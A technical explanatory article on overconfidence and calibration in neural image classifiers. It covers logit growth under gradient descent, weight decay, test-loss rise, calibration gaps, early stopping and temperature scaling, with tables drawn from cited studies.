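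In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study deep networks in which all the layers train and the output grows roughly as the M-th power of the scale of the weights. For a plain network, M is the number of layers, because doubling every weight doubles the signal once per layer. Shortcuts break the exact power law, but Cai and colleagues show that an approximate version is enough, and that a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers satisfies it with M = 50. Their theorem applies to two-class problems with an exponential loss, trained by gradient descent on the full training set from a point where the loss is already very small. From there, the norm of the weights grows as the M-th root of log(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps, and the loss falls slightly faster than 1/(ηt).

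Weight growth is hard to see in a deep network because the weight norm grows only as the M-th root of the logits. The logits still grow roughly as log(ηt), but with M = 50 they can double while the norm of all the weights rises by only 1.4 percent. Someone who tracked only the total weight norm could easily miss their growth.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, more than ten times as long as Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ResNet-50. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

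| Epoch | Norm of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

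The weight norm fits logarithmic growth fairly well. It rose by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400, an eightfold increase in epochs, and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000, a tenfold increase. The training loss fits its predicted rate less well. Soudry and colleagues describe the loss as falling approximately as 1/t, which would be a factor of 10 between epochs 400 and 4,000, but it fell by a factor of about 67. The features were still changing during this run, so the linear theorem was at best an approximation.

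The last two rows come from a network with zero training error. The loss of a correct prediction is always at least 1 minus its confidence, so the average confidence on the training images was at least 0.9999 at epoch 2,000 and 0.99997 at epoch 4,000. A single image could still have much lower confidence. Over 50,000 images, an average loss of 0.00003 adds up to 1.5, and an image that accounted for all of it would have a confidence of only 0.22. The claim that every image's confidence tends to 1 applies to the limit of endless training.

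The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss grows at least as fast as log t if the limiting direction misclassifies even one validation example.

### Weight and logit norms in image classifiers

Mukhoti and colleagues tested weight magnification by training four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and three with focal loss, and plotting the norm of the last layer's weights at every epoch. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each image by a power of 1 − p_y, so images with high p_y count for less. Early in training the focal-loss networks had larger norms, but between epochs 150 and 250 the order reversed completely, and the cross-entropy network had the largest norm from then on.

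This comparison between losses supports the argument only indirectly. The order could have reversed because the cross-entropy network's norm rose or because the other networks' norms fell. Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the norm of the features entering the last layer, averaged over the training set, and found that it was largest with cross-entropy throughout training. Larger features can raise the logits even when the last layer's weights do not grow, because a logit is a product of weights and features.

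Measuring the logits themselves avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues trained a 40-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found that the average norm of the logit vector kept increasing during training. It also increased on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A larger norm does not always mean higher confidence, since adding 5 to every logit can increase the norm without changing the probabilities. But the gradients on an image's logits always sum to 0, so training has little tendency to shift all the logits together. The norm almost certainly grew because the gaps between the logits widened.

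### Contradictory labels

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues needs training examples that the classifier can separate. Mukhoti and colleagues studied a small model in which it cannot. They chose it because weight decay and batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales its inputs, make the weight norms of a deep network hard to interpret. The model is a logistic regression with two weights:

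- Each of the two classes consists of two clusters of points in a plane. The four cluster centres lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 4, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1.
- Mukhoti and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of the points.
- They trained on 4,000 points and tested on 1,000, once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss, without weight decay.

Cross-entropy and focal loss gave the same boundary between the classes, but cross-entropy gave much larger weights and logits. The cross-entropy model's confidence was almost always above 0.9 on the test points it misclassified, while the focal-loss model was much less confident in its mistakes.

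Mukhoti and colleagues present this experiment as the simplest form of weight magnification, but the flipped labels make it a different case. A tenth of the 4,000 labels are flipped at random, so no straight line separates the classes. The cross-entropy loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights, and the weights cannot grow forever. As with the blurred pictures of cats and dogs, the loss on a group of identical points is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency of the label. If 90 percent of the points share a label, the best prediction is 0.9, which is a logit of ln 9, or about 2.2. Larger weights beyond that point increase the loss. The experiment does still show that larger weights produce more confident mistakes.

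Flipped labels do not always have this effect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression with at least as many effective parameters as training examples. The labels contain a constant level of noise, so no linear classifier could be right on all new data. The training examples are still almost surely separable, and the weights diverge as in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights for 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so it can fit a mislabelled picture as long as no identical picture has another label. If two identical pictures had different labels, the loss on the pair would be lowest when each label had a probability of 0.5, and training accuracy could not reach 100 percent.

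### Weight decay and finite training time

With the weight-decay penalty ½λ‖w‖² added, the training objective always reaches its minimum at finite weights. A ten-class network with all its weights at 0 gives every class a probability of 0.1, so its loss is ln 10, or 2.303. Any network whose penalty alone exceeds 2.303 has a higher objective, so with λ = 0.0005 the minimum cannot have a weight norm above 96. The argument that confidence tends to 1 therefore does not strictly hold for any network trained with weight decay.

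Even with weight decay, the limit on confidence can be very close to 1. In the one-weight example with the penalty added, the loss is exp(−w) + ½λw², which is smallest where exp(−w) = λw. With λ = 0.0001 the weight stops at 7.23, for a confidence of 0.9993. With λ = 0.0005 it stops at 5.84, for a confidence of 0.997. Holding the confidence down to 0.96 would take a λ of about 0.013. A network with many weights and layers will have different numbers, but the example shows why nearly all training images can be in the top confidence bin under ordinary weight decay. In Wei and colleagues' run, the logit norm kept increasing with a weight decay of 0.0005. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) argues that an L2 penalty, the same kind of term as weight decay, generally reduces the calibration error of logistic regression, provided that it shrinks the weights without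 much damage to their direction.

Stopping after a finite number of steps has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues compared the weights that gradient descent passes through with the weights that minimise the loss under penalties of different strengths. For any smooth convex loss, including that of logistic regression, the norms along the two paths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and the directions differ by at most 45 degrees, so stopping earlier corresponds roughly to a stronger penalty. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so for them this is only an analogy.

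Computer arithmetic sets another limit. In the standard 32-bit format, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 19 in the ten-class example. The computed gradient on the correct logit is then exactly 0, although the true gradient is not. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), a study of networks that generalise long after they fit their training data, describes how unregularised cross-entropy training can enlarge the logits until rounding errors set the gradient to 0 and learning stalls.

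### Learning-rate cuts, normalisation and augmentation

The theorem of Cai and colleagues measures training time as ηt, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. It assumes a constant rate, but it suggests that progress under a stepped schedule depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In the ResNet-50 run of Mukhoti and colleagues, that sum is 5,280 over the first 150 epochs, 352 over the next 100 and 35 over the last 100. Even if we start the sum at epoch 150, the last 100 epochs should increase its logarithm by only 0.1, and the typical margin by a similarly small amount.

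Logarithmic growth therefore cannot explain the main changes in that run, which came soon after a cut in the learning rate. For example, the order of the weight norms reversed in the 100 epochs after the first cut. Large steps probably keep pushing some hard images back across the decision boundary. While the network misclassifies those images, they limit the growth of the logits, as the single mistake among 100 images did. Smaller steps let the network fit them, and from then on scaling up the logits lowers the loss on the whole training set.

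Gradient size helps explain why a few images still entered the top bin between epochs 300 and 350. In the ten-class table, the gradient on the correct logit is about 100 times larger at a margin of 3 than at a margin of 8. Late training steps therefore act mostly on the images with the lowest confidence, and their confidence can still rise noticeably while the typical margin hardly changes.

In networks with normalisation layers, larger weights do not always raise confidence, but the logits can still grow. Batch normalisation subtracts the average of each feature over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. If a layer feeds directly into such a step, doubling the layer's weights does not change the output, so larger weights there cannot raise the confidence. Cai and colleagues say that their conditions exclude normalisation layers, which they leave to future work. In a standard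 ResNet, however, no normalisation follows the last linear layer, so scaling that layer still scales every logit. Soudry and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes their linear theorem more relevant, because it helps to keep the inputs of the last layer stable.

Augmentation with random shifts and mirror flips effectively enlarges the training set, so the ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues rarely received exactly the same pixels twice. If the shifts move a picture by up to four pixels in each direction, a common choice for CIFAR-10, each picture has 81 positions and, with mirror images, 162 versions. The 45,000 training images then become 7.29 million. A network with 100 percent accuracy on the unaltered pictures may still misclassify some of these versions, and the loss on each one it gets wrong penalizes larger logits.

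*Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, Rony and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation that cross-entropy cannot reach its minimum, so training keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1 after the classification error is 0. The paper also lists reasons why nobody can cleanly follow the loss of a single training image. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can make the network misclassify an image it would otherwise get right, and batch normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. The derivation for fixed images describes the average tendency of an ordinary training run, and individual images can lose confidence from one epoch to the next.

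## When high confidence becomes overconfidence

Larger weights in the last layer enlarge the logits of every image, including new images that the network misclassifies. Confidence therefore rises on new images as well as training images, but accuracy on new images may not. The network becomes overconfident on new images once its average confidence on them exceeds its accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies every training image and 95 percent of the test images correctly. If its average confidence is 0.90 on both sets, it is underconfident by 0.10 on the training images and 0.05 on the test images. If its average confidence is 0.99, it is underconfident by only 0.01 on the training images but overconfident by 0.04 on the test images. Any rise in average confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 improves calibration on the training set, which is the only set gradient descent uses, and worsens it on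 the test set.

### Test loss in the ResNet-50 run

At every epoch, Mukhoti and colleagues measured the ResNet-50's classification error, ECE and average cross-entropy on the training images and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also computed the average cross-entropy separately for correctly and wrongly classified images. The test loss rose markedly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150, and the test ECE rose as well, while the training loss kept falling.

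The misclassified images caused the whole rise in test loss. On correctly classified test images, the average loss kept falling after epoch 150.

Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the entropy of the network's probabilities, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. With ten classes, entropy is 2.303 when all the probabilities are equal and approaches 0 as one class's probability approaches 1. It fell throughout training on both groups of test images, so the predictions became more peaked whether they were right or wrong. Entropy doesn't depend on which class has the peak, but the loss on the misclassified images rose, so the correct class was losing probability and the peak was on a wrong class.

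The curve for misclassified images is harder to interpret because the network doesn't misclassify the same images at every epoch. A cut in the learning rate usually lowers the test error quickly, and the narrow mistakes tend to disappear first. If a network has two mistakes with losses of 1 and 5 and corrects the first, the average loss of its mistakes rises from 3 to 5, although the loss hasn't risen on either image. This effect cannot raise the average loss over all test images, which also went up.

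The published results for the finished ResNet-50 show how large the effect was.

| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 10,000 test images | Before temperature scaling | After temperature scaling (T = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Test ECE (15 bins) | 4.35% | 1.35% |
| Average test cross-entropy | 0.412 | 0.204 |

Mukhoti and colleagues chose T to minimise ECE on the validation images instead of the more usual cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by 2.5 halved the test loss, so about half of the final test loss came from logits that were too large.

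Average confidence before scaling was at most 0.9505 + 0.0435 = 0.994, because it cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. It equaled 0.994 if the network was overconfident in every bin, which is likely at this stage. The average loss on the 495 misclassified images was at most 0.412/0.0495, or 8.3, and probably not much lower, because the correct predictions add little to the total. A loss of 8.3 means the correct class received a probability of about 1 in 4,000.

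### Test loss at a fixed accuracy

The ten-class example from the margin table shows why the test loss falls and then rises even if accuracy never changes. On every test image, the network gives its predicted class a logit that is m higher than the other nine, which are equal, so its confidence is always c = 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ). The network is right on 95 percent of the images. On the other 5 percent, the true class is one of the other nine.

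If the prediction is right, the loss is −ln c = ln(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ). If it is wrong, the true class has a probability of e⁻ᵐ/(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is m + ln(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ). The average over all test images is

L(m) = ln(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ) + 0.05m.

The first term falls towards 0 as m grows, while the second grows without limit. The derivative of L with respect to m is −(1 − c) + 0.05, which is 0 when c = 0.95. The test loss is therefore lowest when confidence equals accuracy, at m = ln 171 ≈ 5.14.

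| Margin m | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average test loss | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 1.461 | 2.461 | 1.511 | −0.718 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.370 | 3.370 | 0.520 | −0.259 |
| 5.14 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 5.193 | 0.308 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 6.022 | 0.322 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 8.003 | 0.403 | 0.047 |
| 12 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 | 12.000 | 0.600 | 0.050 |

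Between m = 5.14 and m = 12, the average loss rises by 0.292. The misclassified images add 0.340, and the correctly classified ones subtract 0.049. This matches the ResNet-50 curves, in which only the misclassified images pushed the test loss up. In the example, the loss on the misclassified images rises from the start, but the falling loss on the correctly classified images outweighs this increase until m reaches 5.14.

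All the test images here have the same confidence c, so they share one bin and the ECE is the absolute difference between c and the accuracy, 0.95. It falls to 0 at m = 5.14 and then rises towards 0.05, the test error.

On training images that the network classifies correctly, the average loss has no 0.05m term and keeps falling as m grows, so training pushes m past 5.14.

The example fits the real network better before temperature scaling than after it. With an error of 4.95 percent, a confidence of 0.994 corresponds to a margin of 7.3 and an average loss of 0.37, not far from the measured 0.412. But the lowest loss possible in the example at that error is 0.306, and the real network reached 0.204 after temperature scaling. A real network is usually less confident on the images it gets wrong, and it often gives the true class the second-highest probability. Both reduce the loss on its mistakes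 once the logits are at a suitable scale.

The test loss can also rise while accuracy improves. In the example, a network with a 6 percent error and a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.359. If further training cuts the error to 5 percent but raises the margin to 8, the loss rises to 0.403. Each remaining mistake adds much more to the loss, which outweighs the reduction from having fewer mistakes.

At large margins, the test loss grows at a rate proportional to the error. With an error of 20 percent, the loss rises by 1.46, from a minimum of 0.940 at m = 3.58 to 2.400 at m = 12. This is five times the rise at 5 percent error.

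The same linear term explains the log t growth in validation loss that Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. If the classifier misclassifies an example with a score of size s, the logistic loss is ln(1 + eˢ), which is always greater than s. The score grows in proportion to log t, so the loss does too. In their convolutional network, the validation loss rose by 0.17 over the last 2,000 epochs while the error stayed almost constant at 8.9 percent. If the loss on the correctly classified images did not rise, the average loss on the misclassified ones rose by about 1.9.

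### When the rise begins

The test loss can rise without a cut in the learning rate, although in the ResNet-50 run it began to rise just after one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) includes a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate. The network's validation loss eventually began to rise, while its validation error kept falling slowly.

Overconfidence can also develop before training error reaches zero. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), a small network's validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.1255. Between epochs 6 and 9, its training loss fell by more than 60 percent, to 0.1598, while validation accuracy fell from 74.77 to 73.60 percent. At that training loss, the network may still have misclassified some training images. The drop in accuracy accounts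 for part of the rise in validation loss, so this run is a less clear example of overconfidence than the ResNet-50.

The ten-class example suggests that a network can become overconfident on new images as soon as its training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy. On any set of images, the best scale for the logits makes average confidence equal accuracy. When training accuracy is higher, the best scale for the training images is therefore too large for the test images. Zero training error only removes the last limit on how far confidence can rise.

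### Which images carry the extra loss

Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, studied the loss on individual images to explain why the average loss on held-out images often rises while accuracy holds steady or improves. They objected to a common explanation that more and more images are classified correctly by a narrow margin, because such predictions can account for only a limited rise. With ten classes, the loss on a correct prediction is never above ln 10, or 2.303, whereas the loss on a wrong one has no upper limit.

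The experiments used fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers, and left out weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout as far as possible. The networks classified small greyscale images from two datasets with ten classes each, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The first experiment trained 95 networks, each with a single hidden layer of 7 to 2,000 units, on 5,000 digits until training accuracy first reached 100 percent. It compared each network's validation results at that epoch with those at the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

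In the small networks, validation loss rose while validation accuracy fell, as in textbook overfitting, but in the larger networks both tended to rise. A further 80 networks, with 1, 3 or 10 hidden layers and various batch sizes and optimisers, behaved the same way, and the increases in loss were much larger on Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two datasets. Venter and colleagues also noticed that networks with a higher minimum validation loss tended to have very large increases later. We would expect this from the ten-class example, because a network with more errors has both a higher minimum and a steeper rise.

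For four of the networks, they then plotted the distribution of losses across images at successive points in training. The loss fell for the vast majority of images and rose for a small minority. The minority's losses came down again on the training set as the network learned to fit those images, but seemed only to grow on the validation set. Some of the weights grew markedly at the same time, especially after the loss on most training images was already low. This agrees with the account of growing logits, but the timing alone doesn't show that those weights caused the extreme losses.

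Venter and colleagues also checked whether the same images had extreme losses throughout training. At each epoch they counted an image as an outlier if its loss was above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where a quarter of the images have losses below Q₁ and three quarters have losses below Q₃. The images with extreme losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, and a large majority of images were never outliers. This helps interpret the ResNet-50 curves, where the group of misclassified images changes from epoch to epoch, because it shows that the losses of the same images rose steadily, at least in these smaller networks.

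The network may still classify an outlier in this sense correctly. The threshold can never exceed 2.5 times Q₃, so if three quarters of the images have a loss below 0.004, any image with a loss above 0.01 is an outlier, even if the network classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.98. The epoch counts therefore mix mild cases with severe ones. The final losses are a safer guide to which images the network gets badly wrong.

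*Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of how confident networks like the ResNet-50 are when they make mistakes. The researchers counted correct and wrong test predictions by confidence level at epochs 50, 150, 250 and 350, for cross-entropy and several other losses. With cross-entropy, many predictions had high confidence from early in training, and by epoch 350 the network often gave wrong predictions a confidence of nearly 100 percent.

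The paper describes the confidence in these histograms as the probability of the true class. This cannot be correct for the wrong predictions, because a true class with a probability above one half would be the predicted class, so no mistake could have a value near 100 percent. The histograms make sense only if they show the probability of the predicted class, which is how the paper defines confidence elsewhere.

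Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the same schedule as Mukhoti and colleagues. They report a weight decay of 0.0005, while Mukhoti and colleagues do not report theirs. Averaged over three runs, the network had a test accuracy of 95.08 percent and a test ECE of 4.36 percent, almost the same as the 95.05 and 4.35 percent in the earlier work. The ResNet-50's overconfidence is therefore repeatable, and it occurs with ordinary weight decay.

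### Fixed and fresh training images

Carrell and colleagues divided the test ECE into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

The inequality holds for any two numbers, but it is useful here because it separates how well the network is calibrated on its training images from how much worse its calibration is on new ones. The second part is called the calibration generalization gap, and Carrell et al. (2022) found it to be no larger than the difference between test error and training error.

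Their experiments used a dataset of 5 million training and 1 million test images, which a program generated to resemble those in CIFAR-10 and a separate network labelled. For the main experiments, they kept only the cars and trucks and tested on 10,000 images. They trained a small vision transformer, a network that cuts each image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, on 10,000 images for 100 epochs without augmentation. They drew its reliability diagrams at three points in training.

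| Batch | Test error and test ECE | Confidence on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 608 | Error still high, ECE low | Well calibrated |
| 992 | Error still falling, ECE rising | Slightly overconfident, most predictions at 0.9 or above |
| 4,032 | ECE close to the test error | Strongly overconfident, most predictions in the top bin |

Before about batch 1,000, training and test ECE were below 0.05, although test error was above 20 percent. The network was often wrong, but its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were approaching 0, and nearly all the remaining miscalibration was the gap between training and test ECE.

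Carrell and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on fresh images. It saw 1 million images once instead of 10,000 images 100 times, so the number of training steps was the same. Its test ECE went to zero, while that of the network trained on fixed images began to climb after about batch 500. They also trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Across these networks, test ECE at the end of training rose almost linearly with test error. With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

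In the ten-class example, if every training picture is new, the network can't have memorised its label, so it makes about as many mistakes on each training batch as it would on a batch of test images. The training loss then includes the 0.05m term too, and gradient descent stops raising the logits once confidence matches accuracy. If training instead repeats the same 10,000 pictures, the network fits them all, the term disappears from the training loss, and nothing in the data limits confidence.

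Carrell and colleagues also state that if training continued forever, the test ECE of a network that fits its training set would converge to its test error. If the confidence on every test image goes to 1, all the images fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 1 and the accuracy is 1 minus the test error, so the ECE, which is the difference between the two, equals the test error. They suggest that their run stopped short of this limit because of its finite length, its final learning rate and binning.

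Ordinary training can bring a network close to the limit, where ECE equals test error. Mukhoti and colleagues trained four kinds of network with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in these eight cases the test ECE was between 74 and 90 percent of the test error. For the ResNet-50, it was 88 percent on CIFAR-10 and 75 percent on CIFAR-100 (an ECE of 17.52 percent and an error of 23.3 percent). On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the proportion was only 31 percent after 100 epochs (an ECE of 15.32 percent and an error of 49.81 percent), so a network can be very overconfident and still be far from the limit.

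The claim that the calibration gap is no larger than the error gap is less informative late in training than earlier. Once training error and training ECE are both close to 0, the two gaps are roughly the test ECE and the test error. If the network is also overconfident in every bin on the test set, its test ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed the test error because average confidence cannot exceed 1. Carrell and colleagues' evidence is more informative for the earlier part of training, when this argument doesn't apply and the bound still held for all six kinds of network they trained. They repeated the comparison with ten classes and 25,000 training images, and say that the bound isn't universal.

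*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) compares a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with the one in Carrell and colleagues' paper and finds that their final reliability diagrams and test errors agree well. The comparison is loose, since Carrell and colleagues provided no code and their main experiment used only two classes. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves a bound on the expected gap between training ECE and test ECE. The main term measures how much the network's results on a pool of images reveal about which of them it trained on. If the network has memorised its training labels, its results reveal a great deal, so the bound allows a large gap.

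### Training ECE before zero training error

Splitting the test ECE into the training ECE and the gap between the two is most useful if the training ECE is always small, because the gap then accounts for almost all of the test ECE. The training ECE stayed near 0 in Carrell and colleagues' networks, but it peaked partway through training in Morosini and colleagues' small network. Both results can be right, because the experiments were very different.

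Morosini and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100. They used several optimisers, each at several learning rates. Expected calibration error (ECE) on the training set peaked at about the same time as sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. When sharpness is too high for the step size, gradient descent overshoots and the loss oscillates. Over the course of training, the correlation between training ECE and sharpness was 0.83 for gradient descent on the full training set and 0.84 for stochastic gradient descent.

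The training loss is also lowest at the logit scale where confidence equals accuracy, which may explain the disagreement. Training ECE stays low if the logits reach this scale quickly and follow it as accuracy improves, but if the training steps overshoot, the logits can be too large or too small for a while. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Carrell and colleagues' result is the better guide for image classifiers of a realistic size, because they trained residual networks and vision transformers on more images. The peak shows that cross-entropy training does not always keep training ECE low. But it matters little for overconfidence at the end of training, when training ECE is close to 0 in both papers.

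### Margins on training and test images

Here m is now each image's logit margin. At zero training error, the average of e⁻ᵐ gives both an upper and a lower bound on the training ECE, so the training ECE approaches 0 as the margins grow. Morosini and colleagues prove that the upper bound, K − 1 times the average of e⁻ᵐ for K classes, holds on any set of images, including the test set. On a test set where some predictions are wrong, there is no lower bound of the same kind.

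On a misclassified image the logit margin is negative, so e⁻ᵐ grows as the logits grow. In the ten-class example at 95 percent accuracy, with a lead of 6 for the predicted class, the average of e⁻ᵐ is 0.95e⁻⁶ + 0.05e⁶, or about 20, and the upper bound on the ECE is about 180. The bound is smallest at a lead of 1.47, where it is 3.9. Since the ECE cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no information at any lead in this example. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds need not guarantee a small calibration error on test images.

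The predicted margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Unlike the logit margin, it is never negative, and it can grow on every test image. On a misclassified image, that growth means the network is becoming more confident in a wrong answer. Someone who tracks only the predicted margin would see what looks like steady progress while the test ECE gets worse.

Their main example of this split is Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update so that all its directions have a similar size. It produced unusually large training margins and drove the training ECE close to 0, but the test ECE stayed high. They attribute this to margins that are large at the training images but collapse when an image changes slightly. The results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, are more mixed.

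| Optimiser | Training accuracy | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test ECE as a share of test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 100.0% | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 | 33% |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 | 32% |
| Muon | 99.5% | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.065 | 33% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 100.0% | 0.006 | 85.0% | 0.020 | 13% |

Muon, plain stochastic gradient descent and AdamW all have a near-zero training ECE and a much higher test ECE. Stochastic gradient descent had the highest test ECE of the four optimisers, but the difference from Muon is about the size of the variation between runs. The ratio of test ECE to test error is almost identical for Muon, stochastic gradient descent and AdamW. The table is therefore evidence of a gap between training and test calibration, but not of one specific to Muon.

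These shares are far below the 74 to 90 percent in the CIFAR networks of Mukhoti and colleagues. One likely reason is that Morosini and colleagues report test results from the step with the best validation result, which came well before step 10,000, the end of training. The training columns appear to describe a later stage, after the networks had fitted the training set, so the training and test columns may come from different steps. The test ECE was probably higher at the end of training.

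To reduce overconfidence, Morosini and colleagues propose CalMO, a loss that adds two penalties to cross-entropy. One penalizes predictions that change when the image changes slightly, and the other penalizes margins that vary steeply with the image. With the Muon optimizer, CalMO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on test data from 0.065 to 0.019, while the training ECE rose from 0.003 to 0.008.

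## Accuracy, calibration and the choice of stopping epoch

If the loss on new images is lowest well before the end of a training run, early stopping can reduce overconfidence. Engineers save the weights after every epoch and keep the copy with the lowest loss on the validation images. However, a network often keeps getting better at naming the right class after its loss on new images has begun to rise, so the saved copy may be less accurate than a later one.

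### What an earlier stop costs

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers at each step, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. Test error and test loss both dropped at epoch 250. The loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error fell from 29 to 27 percent, or about 200 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network gains accuracy by sacrificing the quality of its probabilities. Their curves show that the two changes happened together, but not that one required the other.

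Mukhoti and colleagues measured how much stopping early hurt performance in their ResNet-50 run on CIFAR-10. For each of three criteria, they picked the epoch with the best validation result out of all 350 and tested the network saved at that epoch.

| Criterion for choosing the epoch | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Lowest validation loss | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
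| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% |
| No early stopping | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% |

The two best-calibrated stopping points come just after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 150. Stopping at epoch 151 reduces the ECE by about three fifths compared with the full run, but the model misclassifies 734 test images instead of 495. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that no stopping point gives both the best calibration and the best accuracy.

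That is true of the raw probabilities, but the table omits temperature scaling, which brought the test ECE of the epoch-350 network down to 1.35 percent with no change in its error. The full run followed by temperature scaling therefore had both lower error and lower ECE than the best-calibrated early stop. The difference in ECE is small and comes from a single run. Temperature scaling would probably have improved the epoch-151 network's calibration too, but it could not have corrected that network's 239 extra mistakes.

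### Calibration error and refinement error

Temperature scaling can repair some of a network's loss and not the rest, and Berta and colleagues make that division exact. Let p be the list of probabilities that the network outputs for an image, and let C be the true class frequencies among all images that receive the same list. The expected cross-entropy is then the sum of two terms:

expected loss = E[Σₖ Cₖ ln(Cₖ/pₖ)] + E[−Σₖ Cₖ ln Cₖ].

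The left term is the calibration error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the predicted probabilities. The right term is the refinement error, the uncertainty about the class that remains given the network's output. It is 0 if the output determines the class and largest if the output carries no information about it.

This split is older than deep learning. What Berta and colleagues add is a second way to define the terms. Let g be any rule that turns one list of probabilities into another. They prove that

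refinement error = the lowest expected loss that any g can reach when applied to the network's outputs,

calibration error = the network's expected loss minus its refinement error.

The best g replaces each list p by the matching C. Calibration error is therefore the part of the loss that an engineer could remove after training without changing the weights, while only better training can remove refinement error. Temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged, because dividing the logits by the same T keeps different lists different.

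An invented example with equal numbers of cats and dogs shows how accuracy can improve while calibration worsens. An early copy of a network assigns a cat probability of 0.8 to half the images and 0.2 to the other half, and these probabilities match the actual share of cats in each half. A late copy separates the classes better and is right 90 percent of the time, but it assigns probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005.

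| | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.209 |
| Refinement error | 0.500 | 0.325 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.534 |
| Best temperature | 1 | 2.41 |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 0.500 | 0.325 |

Stopping at the lowest loss keeps the early checkpoint, which is worse than the late one in every respect once both have the right temperature. Temperature scaling halved the test loss of Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50, which resembles the late checkpoint.

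### Two minima in one training run

To follow the two errors during training, Berta and colleagues need to estimate the lowest loss that any rule g can reach. They cannot search over all rules on a few thousand validation images, because a flexible enough rule would memorise the labels. They also prove that, under the exact definition, a classifier that gives every image a different output already has the lowest possible refinement error, however poor its outputs look, since some g could decode them. They therefore allow only temperature scaling. They use the validation loss after temperature scaling to estimate the refinement error, and the amount by which scaling lowers the loss to estimate the calibration error.

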